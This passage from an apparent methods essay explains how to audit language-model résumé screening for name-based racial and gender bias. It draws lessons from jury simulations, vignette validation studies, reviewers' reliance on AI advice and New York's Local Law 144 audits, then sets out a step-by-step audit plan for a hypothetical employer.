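Lukk's audit and Vohra and Ravikiran's audit both report small demographic effects. Lukk's overall bias scores for the 14 models ranged from 0.03 to 0.08 standard deviations. Both audits also give good reason not to rely on transparent side-by-side comparisons. Most models treat everyone equally in such comparisons, but they might not do so when the candidates also differ in other ways.

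Support is much weaker for the idea that ranking generally reverses the bias found in ratings. Lukk found this clearly for one group in one kind of decision. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find it in three others, but their null result applies only to the format they used. Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that part of the reversal might come from forcing models to rank candidates they would otherwise tie. That could explain a difference in transparent sets, but probably not in disguised ones, where the models they tested never tied whole sets even though ties were allowed. They also recalculated Lukk's data and found that the penalty for Asian claimants was slightly larger in disguised sets (0.075 places) than in transparent ones (0.050).

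Both audits also used minimal prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran asked for a priority rank without naming an employer, describing the job or limiting the number of interviews. Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps of several percentage points only after they added such details. A null result from a minimal prompt may therefore not hold in an employer's software, whether the model rates applicants or ranks them.

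The most important format to test is the one the organisation uses. If an employer interviews everyone who scores above 70, the auditor should test many applicants who score close to 70 and count how many move across that threshold when the name changes. If the software picks five people from a list of fifty, the auditor should use lists of fifty different applicants and count who is picked.

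## From one answer to a final decision: deliberation and human review

An audit can test exactly the output an employer uses without testing the employer's final decision. Jury researchers face the same objection, because courts act on the verdicts of juries, while many simulations record only the opinions of individual jurors who never meet. Hiring likewise continues after the model answers, when the employer may apply a cut-off, draw up a shortlist, ask a recruiter to review it, or pass the answer to other software.

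### How jurors' votes become a verdict

When most jurors favour a verdict at the start of deliberation, the jury usually reaches that verdict. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries, about a third of which used real juries, and found that this happens about 90% of the time. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel first reported this pattern in 1966, after interviewing jurors from 225 real trials to reconstruct their first ballots.

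This seems to answer the complaint, since a researcher who knows the jurors' votes can predict most verdicts. But a majority for conviction is weaker than a majority for acquittal. Devine and colleagues combined the results of many studies, mostly of mock juries, to show how six-person juries ended up:

| Jurors favouring conviction at the start | Guilty | Not guilty | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
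| 6 | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| 5 | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| 4 | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| 3 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| 2 | 3% | 79% | 17% |
| 1 | 1% | 92% | 7% |
| 0 | 0% | 98% | 2% |

When four of six jurors favour conviction, the jury convicts less than half the time, but when four favour acquittal, it acquits 79% of the time. This lean towards acquittal may be weaker in real juries. Kalven and Zeisel found that five of ten evenly split juries convicted, and a later field study found that 71% of 24 such juries did. Both samples are small, and some real juries hold their first ballot only after a long discussion.

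### Why a group can shrink or enlarge a bias

It is easier to predict a group's verdict than to predict whether the group will be more or less biased than individuals. In *Bias in Judgment*, Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) found fewer than 30 studies that compared the biases of individuals and groups. Groups were more biased in some, less biased in others and about the same in the rest. To explain these mixed results, Kerr and colleagues used a mathematical model in which the outcome depends on how many members start on each side and how likely each starting split is to produce each decision.

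Suppose something irrelevant, such as the defendant's looks, makes individual jurors 10 percentage points more likely to favour conviction. The next table shows the resulting gap in conviction rates for two kinds of jury. In the 11-person juries, the majority always wins. The six-person juries convict as often as those in the table above.

| Jurors favouring conviction in the two versions | Gap between 11-person juries | Gap between six-person juries |
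|---|---|---|
| 5% and 15% (weak case) | 0.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 45% and 55% (balanced case) | 26.6 points | 11.9 points |
| 85% and 95% (strong case) | 0.3 points | 14.1 points |

When the evidence is balanced, a small shift in opinion gives one side a majority in many more juries, so majority rule turns a 10-point gap into one of almost 27 points. When the case is weak or strong, nearly every 11-person jury starts with the same majority in both versions, and the gap almost disappears. The six-person juries often fail to convict even when a majority favors guilt, so in a strong case their verdicts can differ more between the two versions than those of the 11-person juries.

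Kerr and colleagues show that if a group is equally likely to adopt any position that has at least one supporter, group decisions move towards an even split, which usually shrinks a bias.

Whether the gap shrinks or grows here also depends on the scale. In the weak case, the six-person juries convict 0.26% and 1.71% of the time. The gap is smaller in percentage points than among individual jurors, but the higher rate is now more than six times the lower one, compared with three times among individual jurors.

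Some experiments fit this account. In a 1978 study by Kaplan and Miller, mock jurors thought a defendant guiltier when his own lawyer behaved obnoxiously than when the prosecutor did. The difference was no longer significant after they had deliberated for ten minutes in groups of 12. Kaplan argued that discussion had directed their attention to the evidence. Kerr and colleagues point out that the study used either strong or weak evidence, so majority rule could have reduced the bias without anyone thinking more carefully. In a 1990 experiment by MacCoun, a defendant's unattractiveness raised the conviction rate by 12 points among individual jurors and 18 points among four-person juries. Devine and colleagues likewise conclude that irrelevant factors affect juries most when the evidence is moderately strong.

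The calculations assume, perhaps wrongly, that the irrelevant detail changes jurors' opening votes but not the discussion that follows. Among the evenly split juries in MacCoun's experiment, all four that judged the attractive defendant acquitted, but only three of the ten that judged the unattractive one did. Fourteen juries are too few to settle the matter, but if the pattern is real, calculations based on even an accurate count of opening votes would misstate the detail's effect on verdicts.

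### Several models, or one model asked several times

An employer could imitate a jury by asking a model the same question 11 times and following the majority. If the calls are independent, the calculation for 11-person juries applies directly. Suppose that a model at temperature 1 answers yes to a borderline résumé 55% of the time under the name Emily and 45% under Lakisha. The majority answer will be yes 63.3% of the time for Emily and 36.7% for Lakisha. More calls widen the gap towards the all-or-nothing result at temperature 0.

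On a résumé that the model passes 95% of the time under one name and 85% under the other, voting narrows the gap instead, because both names then pass nearly every time. Whether voting enlarges the employer's overall gap therefore depends on how many applicants are borderline for the model. An auditor who tests single calls can't assume that the voting system has the same gap.

A panel of different models might cancel out some biases, but only if the models lean in different directions. All 20 assistants that Wang and colleagues tested favoured women, so a vote among them would probably favour women too. *Propagation of Individual Bias through Group Judgment* (2002) found a similar limit in people. Majority rule combined individuals' information effectively on some probability problems but did not reduce individual bias on the hardest ones.

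If the models exchange arguments, their votes are no longer independent, so the calculation no longer applies. One model's arguments could change the others' votes, or a single dissent could expose a mistake. The auditor would have to test the whole panel under the employer's rules for discussion and voting.

### How gaps build up over several stages

Most applicants have to pass several stages, and a gap at one stage can carry through to the end. Suppose that 1,000 people with White names and 1,000 with Black names apply for similar jobs. A model passes 40% of the first group and 36% of the second, a ratio of 0.90. If the next stage passes half of each group's remaining applicants, the ratio stays at 0.90. If two further stages repeat the model's pass rates, the ratio falls to 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.73:

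| | White names | Black names | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the model | 400 | 360 | 0.90 |
| After a neutral second stage that passes half | 200 | 180 | 0.90 |
| After three stages that each pass 40% and 36% | 64 | 47 | 0.73 |

An audit of any one of those three stages would find a ratio of 0.90, above the 0.80 that American guidelines use as a rule of thumb for selection rates, but the ratio for the whole process is below 0.80.

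Gaps multiply like this only if each stage treats the groups differently among the people who reach it. If the second stage repeated the model's judgment, everyone who had passed once would pass again, and the ratio would remain 0.90. An auditor who wants to multiply the ratios therefore has to measure each later stage on the people who reach it, not on all the original applicants.

A human reviewer can offset the model's gap or enlarge it. Starting from the same 400 and 360 applicants, three reviewers might produce these results:

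| Share the reviewer passes (White names, Black names) | White names invited | Black names invited | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 200 | 180 | 0.90 |
| 50%, 55.6% | 200 | 200 | 1.00 |
| 50%, 40% | 200 | 144 | 0.72 |

The reviewer in the middle row is not necessarily favouring anyone. If the model held Black applicants to a higher standard, those who passed will be better qualified on average, and a reviewer who looks only at qualifications should pass more of them. This can make the final numbers equal, but it doesn't help the 40 or so people whom the model unfairly rejected because of their names. Other Black applicants get those interviews instead.

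### What reviewers do with biased advice

The largest recent experiment on this question suggests that people may follow a biased model. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men to interview. Two White candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates had similarly good résumés. The fifth lacked the qualifications and belonged to another racial group, which helped disguise the study's purpose.

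Each participant judged one set of candidates without advice and three with recommendations that the researchers presented as coming from an AI system. The researchers controlled how often these favoured White candidates. They based the moderate level of bias on how three real language models had ranked résumés, and also tested the same amount of bias in the other direction. The severe level always favoured one group. The final analysis covered 1,526 scenarios. These are the results for the better-paid jobs:

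| Advice | How often the advice favoured White candidates | How often participants chose more White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the advice was moderately biased, participants' choices matched the system's almost exactly. They resisted slightly when the bias was severe. Those who called the recommendations poor or unimportant were still affected by some of them, and hiring experience did not noticeably change the results.

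The 90% figure is easy to misread because participants had to choose three people, so favouring White candidates meant picking two White candidates and one other. At that rate, each qualified White candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others about 55%, compared with about 75% for everyone without advice. The ratio of the other candidates' chances to the White candidates' chances fell from roughly 1 to 0.58, which is still a very large effect.

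This experiment has several of the weaknesses of a mock jury study. The participants came from an online panel, the candidates were fictional and nobody got a job. A more specific problem is that the résumés were equally good, so participants had little reason to overrule the model's advice and may have used it to break ties. A recruiter who sees that the model has rejected a clearly better applicant might object. Wilson and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether people reduce or amplify a system's bias.

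Evidence from real recruiting is more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, a text-matching system recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could use the list or run their own search. The search results hid names, photographs and gender.

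Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women selected by the share of available men. A ratio of 1 means equal rates:

| Candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| The system's top choices, for all vacancies | 0.70 |
| People recruiters contacted from the system's list | 0.79 |
| People they found by searching after viewing the list | 0.88 |
| Everyone they contacted after viewing the list | 0.85 |
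| Everyone they contacted when they skipped the list | 0.81 |

For the vacancies where recruiters used the list, the system's top choices had a ratio of 0.71, so the recruiters' own selections from it narrowed the gap. Their later searches narrowed it further. Recruiters decided which lists to view, partly according to the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the 0.85 and 0.81 come from different kinds of jobs. This makes Kaya and Bogers' suggestion that viewing the list made the later searches fairer less certain.

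The ratios also don't isolate discrimination, because they compare all the women and men in the database without matching their occupations or qualifications. If most vacancies were for electricians and most electricians were men, the ratio would be below 1 even if the recruiters were fair. The study is good evidence that human review can change the outcome of a real system, but it can't show how the recruiters would have treated two CVs that differed only in the name.

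Differences in the task may explain why the Danish recruiters departed from the system's choices while Wilson and colleagues' participants mostly followed them. The recruiters dealt with candidates of varying quality and could look beyond the list, whereas the participants had five résumés and four minutes. Adding a person to the process doesn't guarantee either result. Kaya and Bogers describe an earlier experiment in which experienced recruiters performed worse than inexperienced ones when given better AI advice, possibly because they paid less attention.

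Reviewers can also create a gap that the model doesn't have. In another study that Kaya and Bogers describe, people chose from lists with equal numbers of women and men. The balanced lists reduced gender bias in some professions, but the bias persisted in others where the people choosing had strong preferences. A name-swap audit of the system that produced those lists could have found no gap even though the final choices favoured one gender.

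### When auditing the model alone is enough

An audit of the model is enough if the claim is only about the model, for example that it gives Lakisha a lower score than Emily for the same résumé.

Auditing the model's answers can also be enough if those answers determine the outcome. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Even when a person approves every interview, the model alone determines who is left out if recruiters see only its shortlist. An audit with the employer's prompt, settings and cut-off can then show whether names affect who reaches the shortlist.

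If anyone or anything can change the model's answer, an auditor has to test the whole process to support a claim about who gets an interview or a job. The test has to include what reviewers see, how much time they have and whether they can bring back rejected applicants. What they see matters because they may respond differently to a bare score, a ranked list and a written explanation. If recruiters read every application with the model's score beside it, the auditor needs to measure how much a lower score for Lakisha reduces her chance of an interview.

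## Checking simulations against real decisions

An audit can use the employer's model, real résumés and the employer's own cut-off and still give the wrong answer. These features make it more like real hiring, but only a comparison with real decisions can show whether its results match them. Researchers have made such comparisons for human decisions about bail, citizenship and hiring, and the simulations matched the real decisions well in some cases and badly in others.

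### Bail on paper and in court

In *Decision Making and Information Integration in the Courts*, Ebbesen and Konecni (1975) studied how judges set bail, the sum an accused person must pay to stay out of jail before trial. They used 18 San Diego judges with experience of bail hearings, which avoided the objection that the participants were students. Each judge read eight invented robbery cases, presented as coming from the city's archives, and wrote down the bail he would set. The researchers varied the amounts that the prosecutor and the defence lawyer recommended, whether the accused had a criminal record, and how strong his local ties were. A man with strong ties had a job and family in San Diego and had lived there for at least four years, while one with weak ties had arrived a month or two earlier and had neither a job nor family there.

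Local ties mattered most. On average, judges set bail about $1,100 higher for men with weak ties and about $600 higher for men with a criminal record. They also set it about $1,000 higher when the prosecutor made the highest recommendation instead of the lowest. Giving local ties the most weight seemed sensible, since people with a job and family nearby have less reason to run away.

Observers then recorded 106 real hearings before five of the same judges. In court, the judges mostly followed the prosecutor. Once the researchers knew what the two lawyers had recommended, information about local ties and criminal record did not significantly improve their predictions of the judges' decisions. Prosecutors tended to ask for more bail when the accused had stronger ties, although some of the averages behind this finding come from fewer than five cases.

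Ebbesen and Konecni also compared the simulation with 63 real cases that had similar recommendations, records and local ties. Again, only the prosecutor's recommendation had a clear effect. They estimated that bail was still about $500 higher, on average, for people with weak ties (p between 0.05 and 0.10), so their conclusion that ties had virtually no effect is too strong. The evidence that judges relied heavily on prosecutors is much better than the evidence that they ignored local ties.

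Ebbesen and Konecni suggest that the judges may have wanted to appear unbiased because they knew a student was studying their decisions. A hiring audit could go wrong for a different reason. If an employer's software also gives the model a score from another tool, the model may mostly repeat that score, and an audit that leaves out the score will exaggerate the importance of everything else.

The researchers could check their simulation because bail hearings are public. Jury deliberations are secret, so jury researchers rarely have anything comparable. Ross points out that every indirect method of studying juries is open to criticism, and that some of the best-known recent research programmes have reached opposite conclusions. The resulting uncertainty about how well juries perform is an obstacle to legal reform, especially for sexual offences. If real jurors reject a myth about rape in a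 questionnaire after their trial, but mock jurors repeat it while deliberating, the real jurors may have given the answer they thought was acceptable, or the mock jurors may have been careless because nothing depended on their verdict. Repeating either study with more people would not show which was right.

### Swiss votes on citizenship

Switzerland offered an unusually good test of vignette studies. Until 2003, some municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters cast secret ballots after receiving a leaflet that briefly described each applicant. Researchers therefore know what information the voters had, which is rarely true of real decisions.

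*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) surveyed 1,979 citizens of these municipalities in 2014. The invented applicants differed in seven ways, including country of origin, education and language skills. Participants read about either one applicant at a time or two, in a paragraph or a table resembling a CV. In one version, they had to choose between two applicants. The researchers also ran this version with students and staff at a Zurich university.

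In the real referendums, the share of votes against applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia was 15 to 19 percentage points higher than for similar applicants from the Netherlands. Other characteristics mattered much less. The table shows how far each survey's estimates were from the real effects of 21 characteristics:

| Survey design | Average error | Largest error | Participants who accepted every applicant |
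|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table | 2 points | 9 points | 56% |
| Two applicants in paragraphs | 3 points | 15 points | 63% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 points | 19 points | 70% |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 points | 17 points | 72% |
| Forced choice between two in a table | 4 points | 21 points | – |
| The same forced choice, university sample | 7 points | 28 points | – |

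The single paragraph looked most like the real leaflet, but it showed no clear effect of any country of origin, so a researcher who chose it for its realism would have missed the main reason voters rejected people.

The paired designs worked better, but the reason is uncertain. Hainmueller and colleagues think that seeing two applicants at a time made participants pay more attention. They note that fewer people accepted everyone and that participants spent about 60% longer on the task. But participants in the paired designs judged 20 applicants instead of 10, so they had twice as many chances to reject someone and spent less time on each applicant.

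Even the best design badly underestimated the overall rejection rate, at 21% compared with 37% in the real votes. It was much better at estimating differences between applicants, which bias audits rely on.

### What employers say and what they do

Hiring studies have been less encouraging. In 2005, the sociologists Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian compared what Milwaukee employers said about hiring people with criminal records with how the same employers responded when such people applied. Pager (2005) published the interview data, which cover 177 employers telephoned in the spring of 2002, as *Consequences of a Criminal Record for Employment Opportunity in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, 2002*. Employers who said they were open to hiring people with criminal records often did not act accordingly when one applied.

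This mismatch has several possible explanations besides dishonesty. In the telephone survey, employers rated how likely they were to hire the person described in a vignette, while the field experiment recorded whether they called the applicant back. An employer could sincerely consider someone acceptable and still prefer other applicants. Pickett (2025), in *Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice*, adds that people struggle to remember a detailed description read to them over the telephone.

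In *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) tried to remove such differences. They sent 3,002 fictitious applications for apprenticeships in Germany, one to each employer, under German or Turkish names. Some applicants had started college and dropped out. Eight weeks later, the researchers invited the same employers to judge eight invented applicants in an online survey, and 480 completed it. Each applicant had a short cover letter, a CV and a school certificate. After rating the applicants, employers saw all eight on one page and chose whom to invite.

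| | Real applications | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants invited | 54% | 59% |
| Effect of a Turkish name | 7.0 points lower | 0.1 points lower |
| Effect of having dropped out of college | 2.8 points higher | 5.0 points lower |

The survey came close to the overall invitation rate but completely missed the penalty for Turkish names. In the Swiss study, by contrast, the best survey got the overall level wrong but the differences mostly right. The similar invitation rates may be partly luck, because the survey included some less educated applicants who were not in the field experiment.

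An obvious explanation is that employers hid their prejudice. But the penalty did not reappear among employers who scored low on a test of the tendency to give socially desirable answers, or among those who spent longest on the survey. The survey also gave a different result for college dropouts, whom employers had no particular reason to pretend to favour. (The effect in the field was too small to distinguish from zero, but the difference between the two experiments was statistically significant.)

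#### Was it a fair test?

Pickett argues that the two experiments were too different to compare. They used different names and photographs, and the field experiment used only one name for each combination of gender and ethnic group. The survey also varied applicants' grades and social backgrounds, which could have drawn attention away from the names. Only 310 of the 3,840 vignettes matched the real applications in grades, social background and education. Employers might also have behaved differently because the researchers could identify them.

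Forster and Neugebauer (2025) reply in *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments* that identical applications would have revealed the earlier experiment, and that real applicants compete with stronger and weaker candidates, whom researchers can't control. Accounting for the particular first names and photographs used in the survey did not change its results.

The researchers also repeated the comparison using only employers who took part in both experiments, but this check is weak. With 480 real applications, the estimated effect of a Turkish name would have a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a seven-point penalty could easily go undetected.

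Pickett is right that one mismatch does not make vignettes useless for studying hiring. But the survey was unusually careful and realistic, and anyone relying on it would have concluded that Turkish names made no difference. Forster and Neugebauer also cite an earlier comparison by Wulff and Villadsen, in which a field experiment found ethnic discrimination that a survey did not.

### Why some vignettes predicted behaviour

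Surveying the right people helps but isn't enough. The university sample in Zurich did badly, but the German survey failed even though it used the same employers who had received the applications. Those employers also saw all eight applicants together before making their final choices, so letting people compare applicants isn't enough either.

A better explanation may be that a vignette could reproduce more of the Swiss voters' decision than of the German employers'. Swiss voters decided from a short leaflet, and a survey could give participants the same facts. German employers compared each application with others that the researchers never saw, and they may also have considered how many interviews they had time for.

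Another difference is that voters give up very little by voting for an immigrant's citizenship, whereas employers have to spend time on every interview. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* suggests that people's stated intentions may match their behaviour more closely when they risk little by acting on them. However, the Swiss and German studies differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

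Language models face no such consequences, so missing information is the more relevant explanation for them. An auditor with the employer's cooperation can avoid this problem by testing the model with all the information the real system receives.

### Running a copy on real applications

The auditor can copy the deployed system, give the copy real applications with only the names changed, and keep its answers away from anyone making hiring decisions. The copy uses the same model, instructions and settings as the original. The nearest equivalent in jury research is Diamond and Zeisel's extra juries, but those had different members from the real juries. This audit goes further than Gaebler and colleagues' audit, which used real applications but not an employer's own screening software.

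The auditor should first run the unchanged applications through the copy and compare its decisions with the live system's. If the two agree on 980 of 1,000 applications, and rerunning the copy also changes about 20 decisions, the copy seems accurate. If they agree on only 850, the copy may be using a different model version or may lack a document that the live system receives.

The auditor should then make two new versions of each application, one with a name like Emily Walsh and one with a name like Lakisha Washington. Comparing the original application with a renamed version would be less reliable, because only one of them would have been edited, and a leftover mention of the old name, for example, could make it look suspicious. If the software ranks applicants against one another, the auditor should change one application at a time and leave the others alone.

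An auditor who tests the copy on past applications gets results quickly and can see which applicants later got interviews. But the employer may have changed the model or the job requirements since then. Testing the copy on new applications as they arrive avoids this problem, though collecting enough may take months. In either case, the auditor must stop the copy from sending emails, updating records or doing anything else that could affect an applicant.

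#### Access and privacy

Outside researchers can rarely run such a test on their own, because the employer has the applications and the software supplier may control the instructions and the model. Either could refuse, or allow access only to jobs where it expects good results. Auditors who can't choose the jobs themselves should report who chose them.

Applicants also sent their details to get a job, not to take part in an audit. The employer can reduce the privacy risk by running the copy on its own systems and giving the auditor only the totals. If the software normally sends applications to an outside provider, this isn't possible, but the audit should at least use the same provider under the same restrictions. Removing addresses and phone numbers protects applicants further but could change the result, for instance if the software uses an applicant's distance from the workplace.

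#### What a new name leaves unchanged

Changing the applicant's name is harder in a real application than in an invented one, because the name may also appear in an email address, a reference or a list of publications. If the software searches the web, it may find the real applicant under the old name and nobody under the new one.

An application can reveal race even after the auditor replaces every mention of the name. If it lists a historically Black college or membership of a Black professional association, the model may still infer that an applicant renamed Emily Walsh is Black. A small gap in results between names could then mean that the model relies on these other clues, rather than that it ignores race. Deleting the clues would make the name matter more, but it would also remove real qualifications and make the application less realistic.

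### New York's audits of selection rates

Auditors can also use real decisions to compare how often different groups succeed. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires this comparison for certain automated hiring tools. An employer may use such a tool only if an auditor has examined it within the past year and a summary of the results is public.

The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. This is below the 0.80 rule of thumb, but the New York law does not set a minimum ratio.

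For tools that score applicants, the law replaces the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the overall median. This can hide a large disparity among the top scorers. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply and half of each group scores above the median, but 15% of the men and 5% of the women are in the top tenth. The official impact ratio is 1, but if the employer interviews only the top tenth, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.33.

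In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit under the law that they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. Some of these low ratios may be due to chance, since many audits include small groups.

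The audits were also less closely tied to real decisions than the law might suggest. About 75% of the reports used data from real applicants, 16% used test data, and the source was unclear in the rest. The law allows test data when there are too few real applicants, but one audit gave imaginary applicants random scores, so its results can't show anything about how the tool treats people.

Auditors may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from different companies and thought that reports from JetBlue, Pfizer and two other employers probably shared some analyses. Pooling gives the auditor more data, but it can hide a problem at one employer that sets a stricter cut-off or attracts different applicants.

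#### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. The auditors left these people out of the impact ratios, which can change the results a lot. Suppose a tool selects 160 of 400 White applicants (40%) and 36 of 100 Black applicants (36%), and another 50 applicants did not state their race. The auditors would report an impact ratio of 0.90, calculated without those 50 people.

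If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 36 / 150, or 24%, and the ratio would fall to 0.60. If it selected all 50, the rate would be 86 / 150, or 57%, and Black applicants would be the favoured group. In general, if the tool selected *s* of *n* known members of a group, and all *x* applicants whose group is unknown belong to it, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from *s* / (*n* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

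Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to audits that reported how many applicants were of unknown race or sex. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. That is still high enough to make a published ratio just above 0.8 unreliable when many applicants' race or sex is unknown.

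### Two measures of a gap

A comparison of selection rates and a name swap answer different questions, even with complete data from the same system. Suppose that two employers each receive 1,000 applications from White people and 1,000 from Black people. An auditor runs copies of their systems on every application under both White and Black names:

| | Selected under White names | Selected under Black names |
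|---|---|---|
| Employer A: White applicants' files | 40% | 38% |
| Employer A: Black applicants' files | 32% | 30% |
| Employer B: White applicants' files | 40% | 36% |
| Employer B: Black applicants' files | 44% | 40% |

If replacing a name with another from the same group makes no difference, Employer A's real selection rates would be 40% for White applicants and 30% for Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. The names would account for only two points of this ten-point gap, and differences in the rest of the applications would account for the other eight.

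Those eight points need further investigation because neither measure can separate the possible explanations. White applicants may have had more relevant experience, or the system may have penalised something common among Black applicants that has little to do with the job. It could also have responded to clues about race that the name swap left in place.

Employer B selects 40% of both groups, so its impact ratio is 1. But its system selects the same applications four percentage points less often under Black names. Black applicants at this employer have stronger applications, which exactly offsets the penalty. New York's required audit would flag employer A but not employer B, even though Black applicants lose twice as many interviews because of their names at employer B.

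## Designing a more realistic audit

An auditor can follow Diamond's advice to jury researchers and start with easy methods, then repeat the work with more realistic ones. She called these steps "Stage One" and "Stage Two". Bornstein recommends the two stages to researchers who want practical influence, because courts have been slow to accept findings from unrealistic studies.

Realistic details can create a gap, as they did in Karvonen and Marks's audit, so finding none in a cheap Stage One audit is not a good reason to stop. Stage One is more useful for measuring how noisy the model is and working out how many applications Stage Two needs.

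Suppose a company called Larkfield uses a language model to screen applications for office jobs. Larkfield's software sends the model a job advertisement and one résumé, and the model returns a score from 0 to 100. Recruiters see only the applicants who score at least 70, about half of all applicants. For popular jobs, the model also ranks these applicants in groups of four so that recruiters can start with the strongest. Larkfield hires an auditor to find out whether applicants' names affect the results.

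### The claim and the system

The auditor starts by writing down the claim to test:

> Larkfield's software passes the same application less often under a name associated with Black Americans than under one associated with White Americans.

The claim that Larkfield's model is more biased than its competitors would be much harder to test. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten bias tests on ten models, and the models rated most biased differed from test to test.

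The auditor also decides in advance what size of gap matters. Here it is two percentage points, which would mean 20 of every 1,000 Black applicants fail the screen because of their names. The plan should also specify the statistical analysis, because small choices can change a conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) describe an adjusted p-value that moved from 0.064 to 0.044 between two interim analyses of the same data because the test used different random numbers each time.

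Next, the auditor copies Larkfield's model version, instructions and settings. The same model may behave differently when run through a different service. Young and Matthews ran a compressed copy of Gemma 3 12B on their own computer and a less compressed copy through an online provider. The two copies rated patients' pain almost identically, but the online one recommended a high opioid dose about 24 percentage points more often. The copies also differed in their serving software and prompt template, so compression may not have caused the difference.

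### Applications and names

For Stage One, the auditor takes a random sample of 400 past applications, which gives a realistic mix of strong, weak and borderline candidates. The model should receive everything that Larkfield's software would send it and nothing else. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included each patient's own pain rating in the case description. The four models repeated that number in 61% to 100% of their answers, so race could have little effect, and the researchers removed the rating. Larkfield's auditor should add or remove a score like this only to match what the software actually sends.

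An auditor without access to real applications can create test applications from job advertisements. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this with 186 advertisements in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. For each one, a language model wrote a résumé with all the required qualifications. It then made a weaker version by removing some of them and a stronger version by adding qualifications the employer preferred. The researchers checked 80 pairs by hand and removed four that contained errors.

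These pairs have a right answer, because one candidate has everything the other has and more. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate 96% of the time, and many of the other models did worse. Larkfield's auditor can run a similar check by deleting a required qualification from 100 applications and seeing whether the scores fall. If they don't, the model is largely ignoring qualifications, and equal scores for Emily and Lakisha would not be reassuring.

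The auditor then picks 20 names associated with White Americans and 20 associated with Black Americans, and randomly gives each application one name from each list, matching for gender. Using several names makes it less likely that one unusual name will distort the result. In one of Young and Matthews's experiments, Gemma 3 12B rated other patients' pain 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's on a scale from 0 to 10, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only White man in the experiment, the model would have seemed to rate everyone else's pain higher than White men's. Young and Matthews did not formally test the difference between the two names, so it may be due to chance.

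A simple check is to leave out each name in turn and recalculate the gap. When *The Audit Decides the Verdict* did this with its 40 name pairs, no main result moved by more than 0.02 standard deviations.

If Larkfield also wants to test Hispanic names, the auditor should word any claim about the results carefully, because a gap could come from the model's assumptions about immigration. *AgentFairBench* (2026) asked two models about names without showing them an application. One model judged people with Hispanic-associated names to be foreign-born in 70% of ratings and the other in 100%, compared with at most 10% for Black- and White-associated names.

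### The output and the disguised arm

The auditor uses Larkfield's own scoring and cut-off. The claim is about who passes, so the pass rate is the main result, but the auditor also keeps the scores in case they show a smaller shift.

Each scoring prompt contains one real application under one name, so the model sees no comparison that would reveal the audit. The ranking step needs an arm that disguises the audit, in which the auditor has the model rank sets of four different applicants and rotates the names across applications and positions. For comparison, the auditor adds sets in which all four names suggest White applicants.

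The auditor should also check whether the disguise works, and it is safer to do this with an open question. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* asked models to choose the purpose of a prompt from a list that included testing for bias. They chose that option for 70% of the disguised sets, but also for 74% of the sets whose names all came from one group. When the models described the purpose in their own words instead, the figures were 2% and 5%, so the list had probably suggested the answer. The auditor should ask the open question about ordinary Larkfield prompts too.

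### How often would the answer have changed anyway?

Suppose the auditor runs the 400 applications under both names, and 24 pass under one name but not the other, a flip rate of 6%. To interpret this rate, the auditor needs to know the noise floor, which is how often the model's decision changes when nothing important in the prompt changes.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* how misleading a flip rate can be without this baseline. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions where gender should not affect the diagnosis. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer 14.9% of the time, but it also changed its answer 14.1% of the time when the researchers paraphrased one sentence instead, and the difference could easily be chance. Without the second rate, the first would look like serious gender bias. For a larger model with 70 billion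 parameters, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. The evidence that gender affected the answers is therefore stronger for the larger model, even though it changed them about half as often.

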